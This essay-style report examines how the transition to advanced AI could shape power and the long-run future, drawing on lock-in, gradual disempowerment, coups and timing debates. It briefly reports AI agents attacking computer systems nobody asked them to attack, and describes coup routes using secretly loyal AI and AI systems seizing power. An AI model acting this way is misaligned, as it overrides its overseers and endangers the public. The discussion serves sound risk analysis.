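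Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. The American treasury secretary said that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). No written statement after the talks included that agreement, so neither government can hold the other to a text.

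The historical evidence gives two reasons for concern. Evenly matched rivals may fight if each overestimates its own strength, and strength in AI is hard to judge because specialists disagree about what OpenAI's published data mean. Leads may also be brief. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher.

A war over AI would make the historical findings on violence much more relevant. So far, the damage from AI systems acting on their own has been small. In an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei says no one was hurt, but fears that a more capable group could do catastrophic damage.

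### What have people consented to?

American voters have had their clearest say in the AI transition through local ballot measures on data centres. On 3 November 2026, they sided against data centres in nearly every such measure. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution.

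These votes are weak evidence about AI as a whole. Someone may use a chatbot every day and still not want a data centre nearby. The measures also reached the ballot in places where people cared enough to put them there, a selection effect like those that complicate the historical studies. National surveys avoid that problem, but they measure general attitudes rather than which rules people would accept. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and one in ten was more excited than concerned.

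Many writers and artists say companies used their work to train AI without permission. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) counts 142 American copyright cases over AI. Matthew Butterick is a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight of them, so he is not a neutral observer, but the cases show that some people whose work was used deny that they consented. In one case, the American government has supported the companies' argument that the law permits such training.

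### What is already hard to undo?

Some early choices are irreversible. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient rather than rely on limiting access. A data centre is also much harder to stop after construction than before, so local votes on new projects have more force than later objections would.

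Money may make other choices hard to reverse. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock-market listing described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Investors with that much at stake have reason to oppose rules that would lower the companies' value, which is the self-reinforcing loop Mahoney described. But investors do not always get their way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

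Laws, contracts and government dependence on AI have been argued about a lot, but there is hardly any data on them. The White House accord has no legal force, so a later Congress could replace it without repealing anything. In September 2026 Trump unveiled America.gov, a website that uses AI to direct people to federal services. Agencies can replace a website if they keep the staff and records to run services without it. It would be evidence of dependence if an agency had tried to stop using AI and failed, or had found the cost too high. America.gov is too new to provide that evidence.

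It is therefore too early to say whether early choices in AI policy will settle most of the result, as early draws do in Pierson's urn, or whether their effects will fade, as when an economy recovers from a shock. Published models and finished buildings are closer to the urn because they are hard to undo, but a company can easily rewrite the rules for its chatbot.

### Where the comparison breaks down

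Researchers had many past transitions to compare and still struggled to separate cause from selection. There is only one worldwide AI transition, and nobody can repeat it. Even if an approach succeeded in 70 per cent of countries, we would not know from that whether the world would fall in the other 30 per cent.

Countries will adopt AI under different laws, so researchers may eventually be able to compare them. But many of them will use models from the same few companies, so a fault in one model could affect them all. Researchers might therefore learn little more from a hundred countries using the same models than from a few independent ones, as with the neighbouring towns in Conley and Kelly's simulations.

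Past transitions also took place while countries and institutions outside them were stable enough to support them. Bulgaria and Romania reformed because they wanted to join the European Union, and the United Nations could send peacekeepers to Mozambique. A government can play this outside role for AI companies within its borders, but no comparable outsider can enforce an agreement between the United States and China.

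The AI transition also differs in being partly economic. AI companies are not trying to overthrow a regime, and existing courts and elections continue to operate. This should make the transition safer than a revolution, because people can still use those institutions to correct mistakes. But there may be no roundtable or founding election, so people may not realize that they are settling the rules. The closest historical parallels are the market reforms after communism and the French reforms in Germany, and in both cases the evidence on lasting effects depends heavily on a few countries or regions.

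Whether a historical finding applies to the AI transition depends on the mechanism that produced it. Several of these mechanisms could operate in the AI transition too, though not all in the same way.

| Historical finding | Likely mechanism | Could it operate with AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Severe violence goes with weaker civil liberties | Armed winners keep control and suppress rivals | Yes, if rivals fight over AI |
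| Early elections can restart civil wars | Losers still have the means to reject the result | Yes, if a party to an AI agreement can quickly break it |
| Some concessions to old rulers last for decades | Those who benefit can block changes | Yes, where laws or contracts give companies a veto |
| Rapid privatisation is hard to reverse | New owners defend what they have gained | Yes, where early decisions create large private stakes |
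| Regimes that foreigners impose seldom become democratic | New leaders lack local support and must also please a patron | Only in part, because AI companies can stay and keep enforcing their rules |
| Long mass campaigns go with more durable democracy | Organisations can withdraw labour and resist the government | Less and less, if AI can replace the people who resist |

### When governments need people less

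The last mechanism matters most for ordinary citizens. Polish shipyard workers and South African miners had few formal powers, but their rulers needed them to work. Governments have also needed soldiers to obey them, and the Soviet army's reluctance to suppress protests in the late 1980s protected the protesters.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could remove this protection without any coup or machine revolt. In their account, economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually comes to fill these roles better or more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to human needs. These changes could reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers may use their wealth to influence a state that no longer needs those workers' taxes.

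People could keep the right to strike but lose their leverage over the government. Suppose full control is worth 100 to a government and sharing power is worth 60. The government will share power only if it would lose more than 40 by refusing. If a general strike would make it lose 50, it shares power. If AI can do most of the strikers' work, the same strike might make it lose only 15, so it refuses.

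*Gradual Disempowerment* makes an argument about the future and does not test it on data. States that live on oil revenue offer a partial test, since they too can fund themselves without taxing most citizens. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that states more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), which followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found its oil, and it stayed one. That gives some hope for countries that have strong institutions before AI replaces much of their labour. But oil states still need people to staff their armies and offices, so the problem with AI may be worse than in even the worst of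 them.

How soon this could happen depends on how fast the transition goes, which is disputed. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that organisations will adapt slowly, workers will keep their bargaining power for longer and have time to turn it into legal rights. Even on faster forecasts, AI may replace office work before physical work. Electricians and construction workers could still stop a data centre opening, and the ballot measures show that local voters can sometimes do so too.

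AI companies still need human researchers, so the 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have a kind of leverage that most of the public lacks. They could refuse to work on a project they considered reckless. A superhuman AI researcher, as Lifland and colleagues define it, would largely remove that leverage. They expect one in 2027.

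## Could the way AI arrives settle the very long run?

Chile took a generation to replace Pinochet's electoral law, and the Soviet regime lasted 74 years, but the evidence for effects that last centuries is much weaker. The claim that the way AI arrives could matter for thousands or even millions of years therefore needs a strong argument. The default view is that it can't, because the effects of almost anything people do now will eventually "wash out" as later events overwhelm them.

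People who hold this view often make an exception for human extinction, because nothing that happens later can reverse it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill replies that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50 per cent. If both chances were 50 per cent, there would be only a one in four chance that our region stayed empty. Preventing extinction would therefore mostly affect who lives here, and its long-run value would depend on whether people built a better civilisation than their replacements would.

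The same applies to an AI takeover, after which the AI would probably build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who fears the long-run effects of a takeover already accepts that events this century can change how good the far future is. This is a good reply to people who worry only about extinction and AI takeover. It doesn't refute a sceptic who is willing to stop worrying about takeover too, so MacAskill also has to explain how something short of extinction could have lasting effects.

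### What counts as settling the future

MacAskill uses "persistent path-dependence" for effects that meet three conditions: they could easily not have happened, they last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and they change how good we should expect the future to be. The third condition goes beyond what Mahoney and Pierson meant by path dependence. A coin toss that permanently decided which side of the road people drive on would meet the first two conditions but not the third.

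A related term is lock-in. MacAskill prefers the definition that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially everything people can do.) They call a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. In "global value lock-in", the feature is the set of values that powerful actors hold. People often use "lock-in" to mean a state that nobody can escape, which leaves out a ruler who could give up power at any time and never does.

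Society can keep changing and still meet this definition. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world through AI, its system of government might change many times, but the range of likely futures would still have narrowed. The definition also has no sharp boundary, because it does not specify how far uncertainty has to fall.

MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, the same share that the first draw settles in Pierson's urn. This is a personal judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. He attributes most of the fall to events other than extinction or AI taking control from humans. A fall of a third would still leave much uncertain. If the future will turn out either good or bad, with even odds, removing a third of the variance would move the odds to about 79 to 21 in one direction or the other. Even after a favourable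 century, the future would still have about a one in five chance of turning out badly.

### Why change might stop

Governments and values have always changed, but they might not always do so. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. In the past, people lost control of what they had built because they died, their successors wanted different things, or inventions, disasters and enemies upset their plans. Advanced AI might weaken all of these causes.

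The most direct way to make rules last is to have AI enforce them. Suppose a government that dominates the world wants to keep its constitution for ever. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, gives it authority over military and police machines, and stores copies of it in several places so that no single accident can destroy them all. An AI that keeps learning might drift from its original goals, so the government periodically reloads the stored original to check the later versions. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to tell the Supreme Court what they meant. Two rival states could similarly bind themselves to a treaty, if each could verify that the other's machines would obey it.

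This scheme requires developers to give an AI a goal and confirm that the AI has adopted it, which they cannot yet do reliably. The ghosts would also face questions they had never considered. Madison could explain what he meant by freedom of the press, but he had no intentions about social media. An AI enforcing an old constitution would have to extend it to new cases, and its answers would depend on its training as well as the text.

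Very long lives would remove another source of change, the death of rulers. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him, and filling the Politburo, army and police with copies. Medicine that stopped ageing would also give rulers a selfish reason to hold on to power, because they could enjoy it for much longer.

Rulers who did die could still choose their successors' values. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI, with preferences that their designers have chosen. A dictator who chose those preferences would need no secret police, because the population would sincerely support the regime. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, even a free society could end it unintentionally by designing the next generation to agree with the current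 one.

People might also make their own beliefs permanent. Someone who could edit their own mind might make their religious faith immune to evidence, or adopt a political loyalty that included the wish to keep it. Extremists might do this first, but MacAskill thinks social pressure could lead many others to permanently reject unpopular views.

The remaining mechanisms would reduce disturbances from outside. New inventions have often upset old powers, but a civilisation that had discovered nearly everything would face few new ones. Better forecasting would help its rulers avoid blunders and prepare for natural disasters. A single dominant state would have no foreign rivals strong enough to challenge it. If several powers survived, weapons that strongly favoured defenders could keep their borders fixed.

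Star systems might be easy to defend indefinitely, unlike castles and trenches, which gave defenders only a temporary advantage. If so, the first owners could keep them, whether they had arrived first or won them at an auction. The claims might also come early, since by MacAskill's estimate a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light.

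Nobody has seen any of this happen. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history, identifies lock-in as a weak point of the series and calls his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" (Cold Takes, *Weak point in "most important century"*). Most of the mechanisms also require AI that is both extremely capable and reliably obedient, so if such AI proves impossible, most of them fail together.

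### How a short hold on power could become a long one

A ruler would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that is secure for only ten years. It uses those years to secure another twenty, then uses those to secure forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. The table shows a regime's chance of survival under three assumptions.

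| Chance of losing power in each period | Still in power after 20 periods | After 100 periods | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 12% | 0.003% | 0% |
| Starts at 10% and halves each period | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Starts at 10% and halves until it reaches 1% | 70% | 31% | 0% |

In the second case, the regime has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the first period and a 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5 per cent chance of surviving the first two. After that its chances fall more and more slowly, levelling off at about 81 per cent. In the third case, a risk of only 1 per cent per period eventually brings the regime down. A regime that controlled its own population perfectly could still face a risk like that from a foreign rival or a quarrel among its leaders. To rule permanently, a regime would therefore have to remove outside disturbances as well as increase its control.

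The length of a period matters too. In MacAskill's example each period is twice as long as the last, so twenty of them take more than ten million years. Even a 12 per cent chance of lasting that long would be extraordinary. The example assumes that a regime can keep doubling the time it is secure for, which is questionable because past regimes could not. Revolutionary governments often grew stronger in their early years, but they weakened as their founders died.

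### How the route could choose the rulers

Even if an early order would last, the manner of the transition may not have a lasting effect. Suppose the same government, with the same aims, would come to dominate the world whether by treaty or by war. The war would be a disaster for the people it killed, but the world a million years later might be much the same either way.

The way AI arrives affects the very long run only if it changes who holds power or which norms survive, and that change lasts. Suppose a rushed transition raises the chance of rule by a small group from 10 to 20 per cent, and such a group has an 81 per cent chance of keeping power for ever. The rush then adds about eight percentage points to the chance of permanent rule by a small group.

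The speed of the transition could affect who wins. If AI rapidly improves AI, MacAskill expects even a small lead to become decisive, whereas a slower pace would give rivals time to catch up. A very fast transition might also bring sudden dangers, such as biological weapons that many people could make. Governments might respond with mass surveillance, which would also help them stay in power. Surveillance adopted as an emergency measure could then provide the first ten years of security in MacAskill's example.

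The effect of violence is less clear. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, doubts that a war of medium size by historical standards would much affect the very long run. A war that decided who controlled the most advanced AI could be an exception, even if it killed fewer people than past wars that had no such effect.

The most detailed account of how the route could select the rulers comes from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal can stop a coup today. The paper identifies three ways a small group could then seize power:

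- A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey the leader alone.
- Someone trains AI systems to be secretly loyal to them. If those systems help to build later ones, they could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people have exclusive access to the most capable AI, and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into computer systems.

All three depend on choices that people make during the transition, so the rules they adopt could change who ends up in power, even with the same technology. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that military AI follow the law rather than one person's orders, and that auditors check for hidden loyalties. They also want several independent groups to have access to powerful systems.

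A peaceful transition would not be enough to prevent such a coup. An elected president could acquire an obedient robot army through ordinary purchases, with the legislature's approval, and later turn it against the legislature. Who controls the machines and who can check them matter more in this case than whether the transition is violent.

The paper's argument is based on scenarios, which can't show how likely such a coup is. Restraint by one company might achieve little if a less scrupulous rival took its place. Secret AI development may also be partly a result of a leader's existing desire for absolute power, which a ban on secrecy would not remove.

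A coup might not leave its leader in charge for long, either. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong, one commenter argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with the task and could not easily use people to control it. That would make it easier for AI systems with their own aims to take power. If they did, the coup would still have affected the long run, but the values that lasted would be the AI's.

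To meet MacAskill's third condition, we also need to know which outcomes would be better. He argues that people who win absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that they would never have to defend their moral views against critics. A dictator might still reflect carefully or give up power, but MacAskill thinks both are less likely than in a society with open debate. This is a reason to prefer routes that keep power dispersed, though we still wouldn't know which dispersed arrangement would turn out best.

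### Would early leads last?

With most past technologies, other countries copied the leaders and caught up. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses an economic model to examine when this might not happen with AGI. In the model, a leading economy starts ahead of a follower in AI quality, AI use and computing hardware. Each lead tends to fade as the follower imitates and invests. But the leads can also reinforce one another, because wider use helps developers improve their AI, better AI attracts wider use, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

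Suppose a lead in quality and a lead in use would each shrink by 20 per cent a year on its own, but each also adds 30 per cent of its size to the other each year. If the two leads start out equal, both will instead grow by 10 per cent a year.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing the strength of these effects at random from wide ranges. The gap tended to close in about 21 per cent of them and widened slowly in another 28 per cent. In the remaining 51 per cent, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

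Sytsma stresses that these shares are not forecasts. They depend heavily on whether a lead in AI quality speeds up its own growth, as it would if AI did AI research. The range Sytsma chose produces this effect in about five out of eight runs, and those runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. In the roughly 1,500 runs without the effect, the gap tended to close in a little over half, and only 82 produced a hundredfold gap.

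The model therefore mostly fits the view that early leads fade or stay modest, unless AI accelerates its own development. Lifland and colleagues expect that acceleration soon, while nostalgebraist doubts that the recent data show it has begun.

Whether AI is self-accelerating also affects how much a follower could do about the gap. In one test, the follower waited until the leader was five times richer, then imposed strict controls on the leader's access to advanced hardware. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, the controls prevented it in 93 per cent of those without self-accelerating AI, but in only 12 per cent of those with it. If the follower acted much earlier, the 12 per cent rose to about 25 per cent.

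A hundredfold gap after 20 years would not settle the very long run. Sytsma does not claim such dominance would be permanent, and the model leaves out alliances and AI that escapes human control. A leader would also need something like MacAskill's mechanisms to turn an economic lead into lasting control.

### Could anyone steer the outcome?

Garfinkel objects that a technology can transform the world without giving anyone leverage over the far future, by which he means the chance to influence something that could go either way and then stay foreseeably better or worse. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people today would have struggled to find anything useful to do, and the same seems true of the people who first developed the wheel, steel and electricity. Apart from the major religions, Garfinkel sees few examples of choices whose effects lasted for many centuries,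 and fewer still where anyone could have predicted whether those effects would be good. He thought truly irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely any time soon, even if progress was rapid.

He said this in 2018, and expectations have changed since. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will begin within ten years at more than one in three. But faster progress does not by itself give anyone influence over the far future. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that if AI replaced human labour in most fields, the closest historical parallels would be the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. By the reasoning in his talk, neither revolution was clearly a good time to try to steer the far future.

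MacAskill answers that AI could remove the causes that made the effects of earlier choices fade. People could use it to create successors who would never die or change their minds, which no factory owner in 1780 could do.

Political choices may also have offered more leverage than technical ones. The Englishman could do little about the steam engine, but in 1787 a few dozen Americans drafted a constitution that is still in force. Garfinkel himself cites it as a decision whose effects have lasted for centuries. MacAskill suggests that its drafters may even have reached escape velocity. They will have done so if the United States leads the world to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and AI then enforces institutions based on the constitution's liberal values.

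The example also supports Garfinkel's doubts about foresight. The constitution of 1787 protected slavery, which ended only after a civil war. If its framers could have enforced the original text for ever, they would have preserved slavery too.

Distance could also weaken an early order. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a message would take about 100,000 years to cross it, and distant settlements could change a great deal before it arrived. The enforcement scheme could partly solve this problem, because if every spacecraft carried a copy of the original AGI, each settlement could check its rules against that copy without contacting Earth. Even if the settlements' cultures drifted apart and the early years no longer affected how people lived, the first division of territory might persist.

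A reader of Forethought's summary raised the further problem that several immortal rulers or AI institutions with conflicting values might survive, then compete until some destroyed the others. Natural selection would favour the values best suited to winning, which might be the same however the transition had been made. If attack were easier than defence, this competition could erase the effects of the transition even among rulers who never died. Weaker powers could survive and keep their own values if defence were much easier.

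## If the end state would be good, does the route still matter?

Japan still uses the constitution that its American occupiers drafted. Someone who thinks it has served Japan well might conclude that its origins no longer matter. Similarly, if the AI transition ended in a good society, people living there centuries later might not care who had made the decisions along the way.

### Three claims about the route

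People who say the route matters may mean that it changes which end state a society reaches, that it changes how stable and accepted that end state is, or that coercing or excluding people along the way matters in itself.

Suppose a company with far better AI than anyone else promises the world a charter that guarantees individual rights and shares out the wealth from AI fairly. It plans to put the charter into force without asking anyone. An elected convention could agree on the same text, but would need five years. People could object to the company's plan for quite different reasons:

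- Someone who accepts only the first claim doubts that the company will keep its promise. If it did, they would have no complaint.
- Someone who accepts only the second expects the company to keep its word, but thinks people who had no say will resent the charter and may overturn it.
- Someone who accepts only the third expects the company's charter to be just as fair, popular and durable as the convention's. They still think the company wrongs people by deciding for them.

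History can help test the first two claims. The evidence on the second is mixed. Olar and Neundorf found somewhat lower support for democracy after elite-centred transitions, but the Rhineland's new elite fought to keep laws the French had imposed. No study of past transitions can test the third claim, because it concerns what people owe one another.

### Aiming for a waypoint

The first claim matters most to people who do not yet know what a good end state would be. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill contrasts three ways of steering without that knowledge.

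Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it. MacAskill objects that each generation has been confident in its ideal and its descendants have found the mistakes obvious. The opposite approach, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering", is to solve the most urgent problem and then move on to the next. MacAskill sees a lot in its favour but doubts it can handle many huge problems at once. For example, it gives no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer first.

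MacAskill's alternative is to aim for a "viatopia", an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. People lost in the wilderness can see that they should climb to higher ground before they know where they are going. He thinks a society can likewise seek things that would help it reach almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It should also keep many futures possible, help better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

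MacAskill gives a more exact definition in a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* If the best feasible future is worth 100, a viatopia must have an expected value of at least 50. A society with an even chance of ending up at 100 or 0 would qualify, and so would one that was certain to end up at 50.

One version of viatopia is the "long reflection", which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed earlier. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then debate what the best society would be. MacAskill now thinks the reflection might not take long, because superintelligent AI could do a lot of thinking quickly. Another version comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined many communities pursuing different ideals, with everyone free to leave and nobody able to impose their ideal on the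 rest.

Critics can fairly say that viatopia is too vague to guide action. MacAskill asks whether to speed up or slow down, for example, but his list includes both scientific knowledge, which favours speed, and a low risk of catastrophe, which favours caution, and he does not say how to weigh them. Keeping options open can also conflict with stability, since a constitution that protects open debate has to rule some choices out. MacAskill calls the list provisional and accepts that only a "sufficiently-specified" version could serve as a guide. Even the vague version counts against a few decisions, such as dividing up the galaxy permanently before most people have thought about it.

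A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected to the word "we" in the essay, arguing that if people could have a productive discussion about where to go, they would already have had it. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, accepts that few people care about making the distant future as good as possible. He hopes a viatopia could win them over by being pleasant to live in, and then gently encourage them to become wiser. This may be realistic, but it would lead people towards a goal they did not choose, which would trouble anyone who accepts the third claim.

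Another reader asked whether society should remain a viatopia forever and never settle on a final answer. Arel describes a similar proposal by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, in which people reflect carefully at every step instead of working out one grand plan. This would protect a society from committing itself to a future that only seemed magnificent. But a rule against ever settling would itself be a permanent commitment, and somebody would have to enforce it. Some questions are also decided by default. If a society debates for a century whether to create digital minds and creates none in the meantime, it has in effect decided against them for that century.

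Enforcement is a problem for the long reflection too. While the debate went on, some authority would have to stop anyone from making irreversible choices, and an authority that strong might also be able to decide who won. Keeping society unchanged could also slow moral progress, because people learn from trying new ways of living as well as from argument.

### Would everyone reach the same answer?

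The route would matter much less if reflection eventually led everyone to the same values. Even a dictator might then work out what was best and do it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, held this view.

There are some reasons to believe the end state would be good. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and attitudes to slavery and to women have improved over the past few centuries. Superintelligent advisers could correct errors of fact and logic. People who were millions of times richer could afford to be generous.

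MacAskill and Moorhouse think these reasons are weak. People agree about health partly because it is useful for almost any kind of life. Once technology has supplied such things, one group may want pure bliss and another the fulfilment of complicated ambitions, which could require very different worlds. People may also agree now because they have reflected so little, just as two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

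Past moral progress often depended on people who could speak up for themselves. Chickens cannot do this, and designers could create digital minds that never complained about servitude. Advice helps only those who want it, and politicians mostly choose advisers who share their outlook. Wealth does not reliably make people generous either. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes but give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that.

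Their main argument is a dilemma. If moral questions have correct answers that do not depend on what anyone thinks, those answers may be so strange that people who learned them would not want to act on them. If there are no such answers, nothing would lead people with different starting points to the same views. The first half is weaker than the second, because arguments have sometimes persuaded people to make large sacrifices, as when some American slaveholders freed the people they had enslaved.

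People who think about these questions already disagree about what a good future would be. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must keep recognisably human values, with the view that AI could be a worthy successor. Both sides want to avoid catastrophe, but their disagreement about what should come next may be deep.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in compromise. If most people wanted a comfortable human society and a minority wanted to create as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take the other galaxies within reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted.

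But this works only if someone with the right values has something to bargain with. Suppose one person in a thousand would come to hold those values and act on them. If rulers were chosen at random, a group of ten would have about a 1 per cent chance of including such a person, while a group of 10,000 would almost certainly include one. Compromise can also fail if the majority bans what a minority values most, or if people extract concessions by threatening to create things that others find terrible. The route to advanced AI affects how many people hold power and what rules they bargain under, so the most promising way to reach a great future without full agreement depends partly on that route.

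All of this assumes that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in a companion essay. Someone who thinks that any rich, free and peaceful society would be nearly as good as possible has less reason to worry about the route, because many routes could lead to such a society.

A capable and benevolent AI might also repair early mistakes, such as stolen property and unfair institutions, even if people never agreed. Some mistakes are certainly repairable, since Chile removed Pinochet's appointed senators without help from AI. But the argument assumes that the transition has already produced a benevolent AI and given it enough authority. Suppose a careful transition has a 90 per cent chance of doing so and a rushed one has a 70 per cent chance. Even if the AI could repair every other mistake, it could not make up for the 20 per cent of cases in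 which the rush kept it from existing or from having that authority. The AI might also have to impose its repairs on people who rejected them.

### What waiting costs

A more careful or inclusive route usually takes longer, and people die in the meantime. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to draw attention to the risk of human extinction from AI, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people now alive would often do best to accept a high risk. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

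Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Their life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence with a probability *x* of killing everyone would raise life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so by this measure any risk below about 97 per cent is worth taking. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

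That calculation compares launching now with never launching. In a second model, people can wait while researchers make AI safer. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year cuts it by five percentage points. In the model, 2.5 per cent of people die each year, and half of those would have survived a launch, so waiting a year lowers the share of people saved by about 1.25 points. Waiting is worthwhile at first because the gain is larger than the loss. By the time the risk has fallen to 19 per cent, the two are about equal, and it is time to launch.

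Bostrom's formula gives these results for different rates of safety progress:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% | Risk at launch after starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 50% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waiting is pointless if safety research advances very slowly, and a long wait is unnecessary if it advances very fast. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after AI becomes capable enough, when researchers can study the real system, so he suggests moving quickly until then and pausing briefly, for months or perhaps a few years, before full deployment. He also warns that a pause could backfire, for instance by pushing development into military programmes or by creating a powerful apparatus to enforce it.

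The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom assumes that people with an average of 40 years left face the same 2.5 per cent risk of death every year, but most of them are young and will die much later. At that rate, about 200 million people would die each year, more than three times the real number. With realistic death rates, the best wait in the 50 per cent example rises from about nine years to more than fifteen.

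The model also counts only people who are already alive. For them, a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies is as bad, on average, as the certain death of 20 per cent of people. But only the first could end humanity, because the second would leave billions of survivors who could have descendants. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations should therefore accept less risk than Bostrom's figures suggest. Bostrom said when he introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum that he had originally planned to analyse the timing from that perspective too, but had set it aside for future work that he might never do.

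The mathematician Olle Häggström considers that choice reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that few people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000, and that the paper ignores such preferences. He is guessing what people would say, and their answers might depend on their age and health. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

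Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

### When nobody asked

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers borrowing the rule of informed consent from medicine, where a patient can refuse an operation. He concludes that this rule does not suit decisions that affect everyone, because almost no large project could go ahead if each person had a veto. He still thinks companies owe the public a democratic decision, even if their plans succeed, because those plans would transform everyone's life.

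Philosophers disagree about whether a fair procedure matters when it would not improve the result. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished cases by whether there is a right answer apart from the procedure. In a criminal trial there is one, since the defendant either committed the crime or did not, and the trial is an imperfect way to find out. In a series of fair bets there is no separate right answer, and whatever distribution of money results is fair because the gamblers actually placed those bets. Nobody could justly impose the same distribution on the grounds that betting might have produced it.

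Decisions about AI involve both kinds of question. Whether a system is likely to escape human control is a question of fact, and experts may answer it better than voters. There may be no single right answer to how much risk people should take for a longer life, or how to divide new wealth. On those questions, the company in the earlier example could not justify its charter by saying that a convention would have chosen the same text.

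Knowing the right answer may not entitle anyone to enforce it. As David Estlund put it in *Democratic Authority* (2008), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thought a legitimate procedure must be fair and also tend to make good decisions. He didn't think fairness alone was enough, since tossing a coin between two policies would treat everyone equally.

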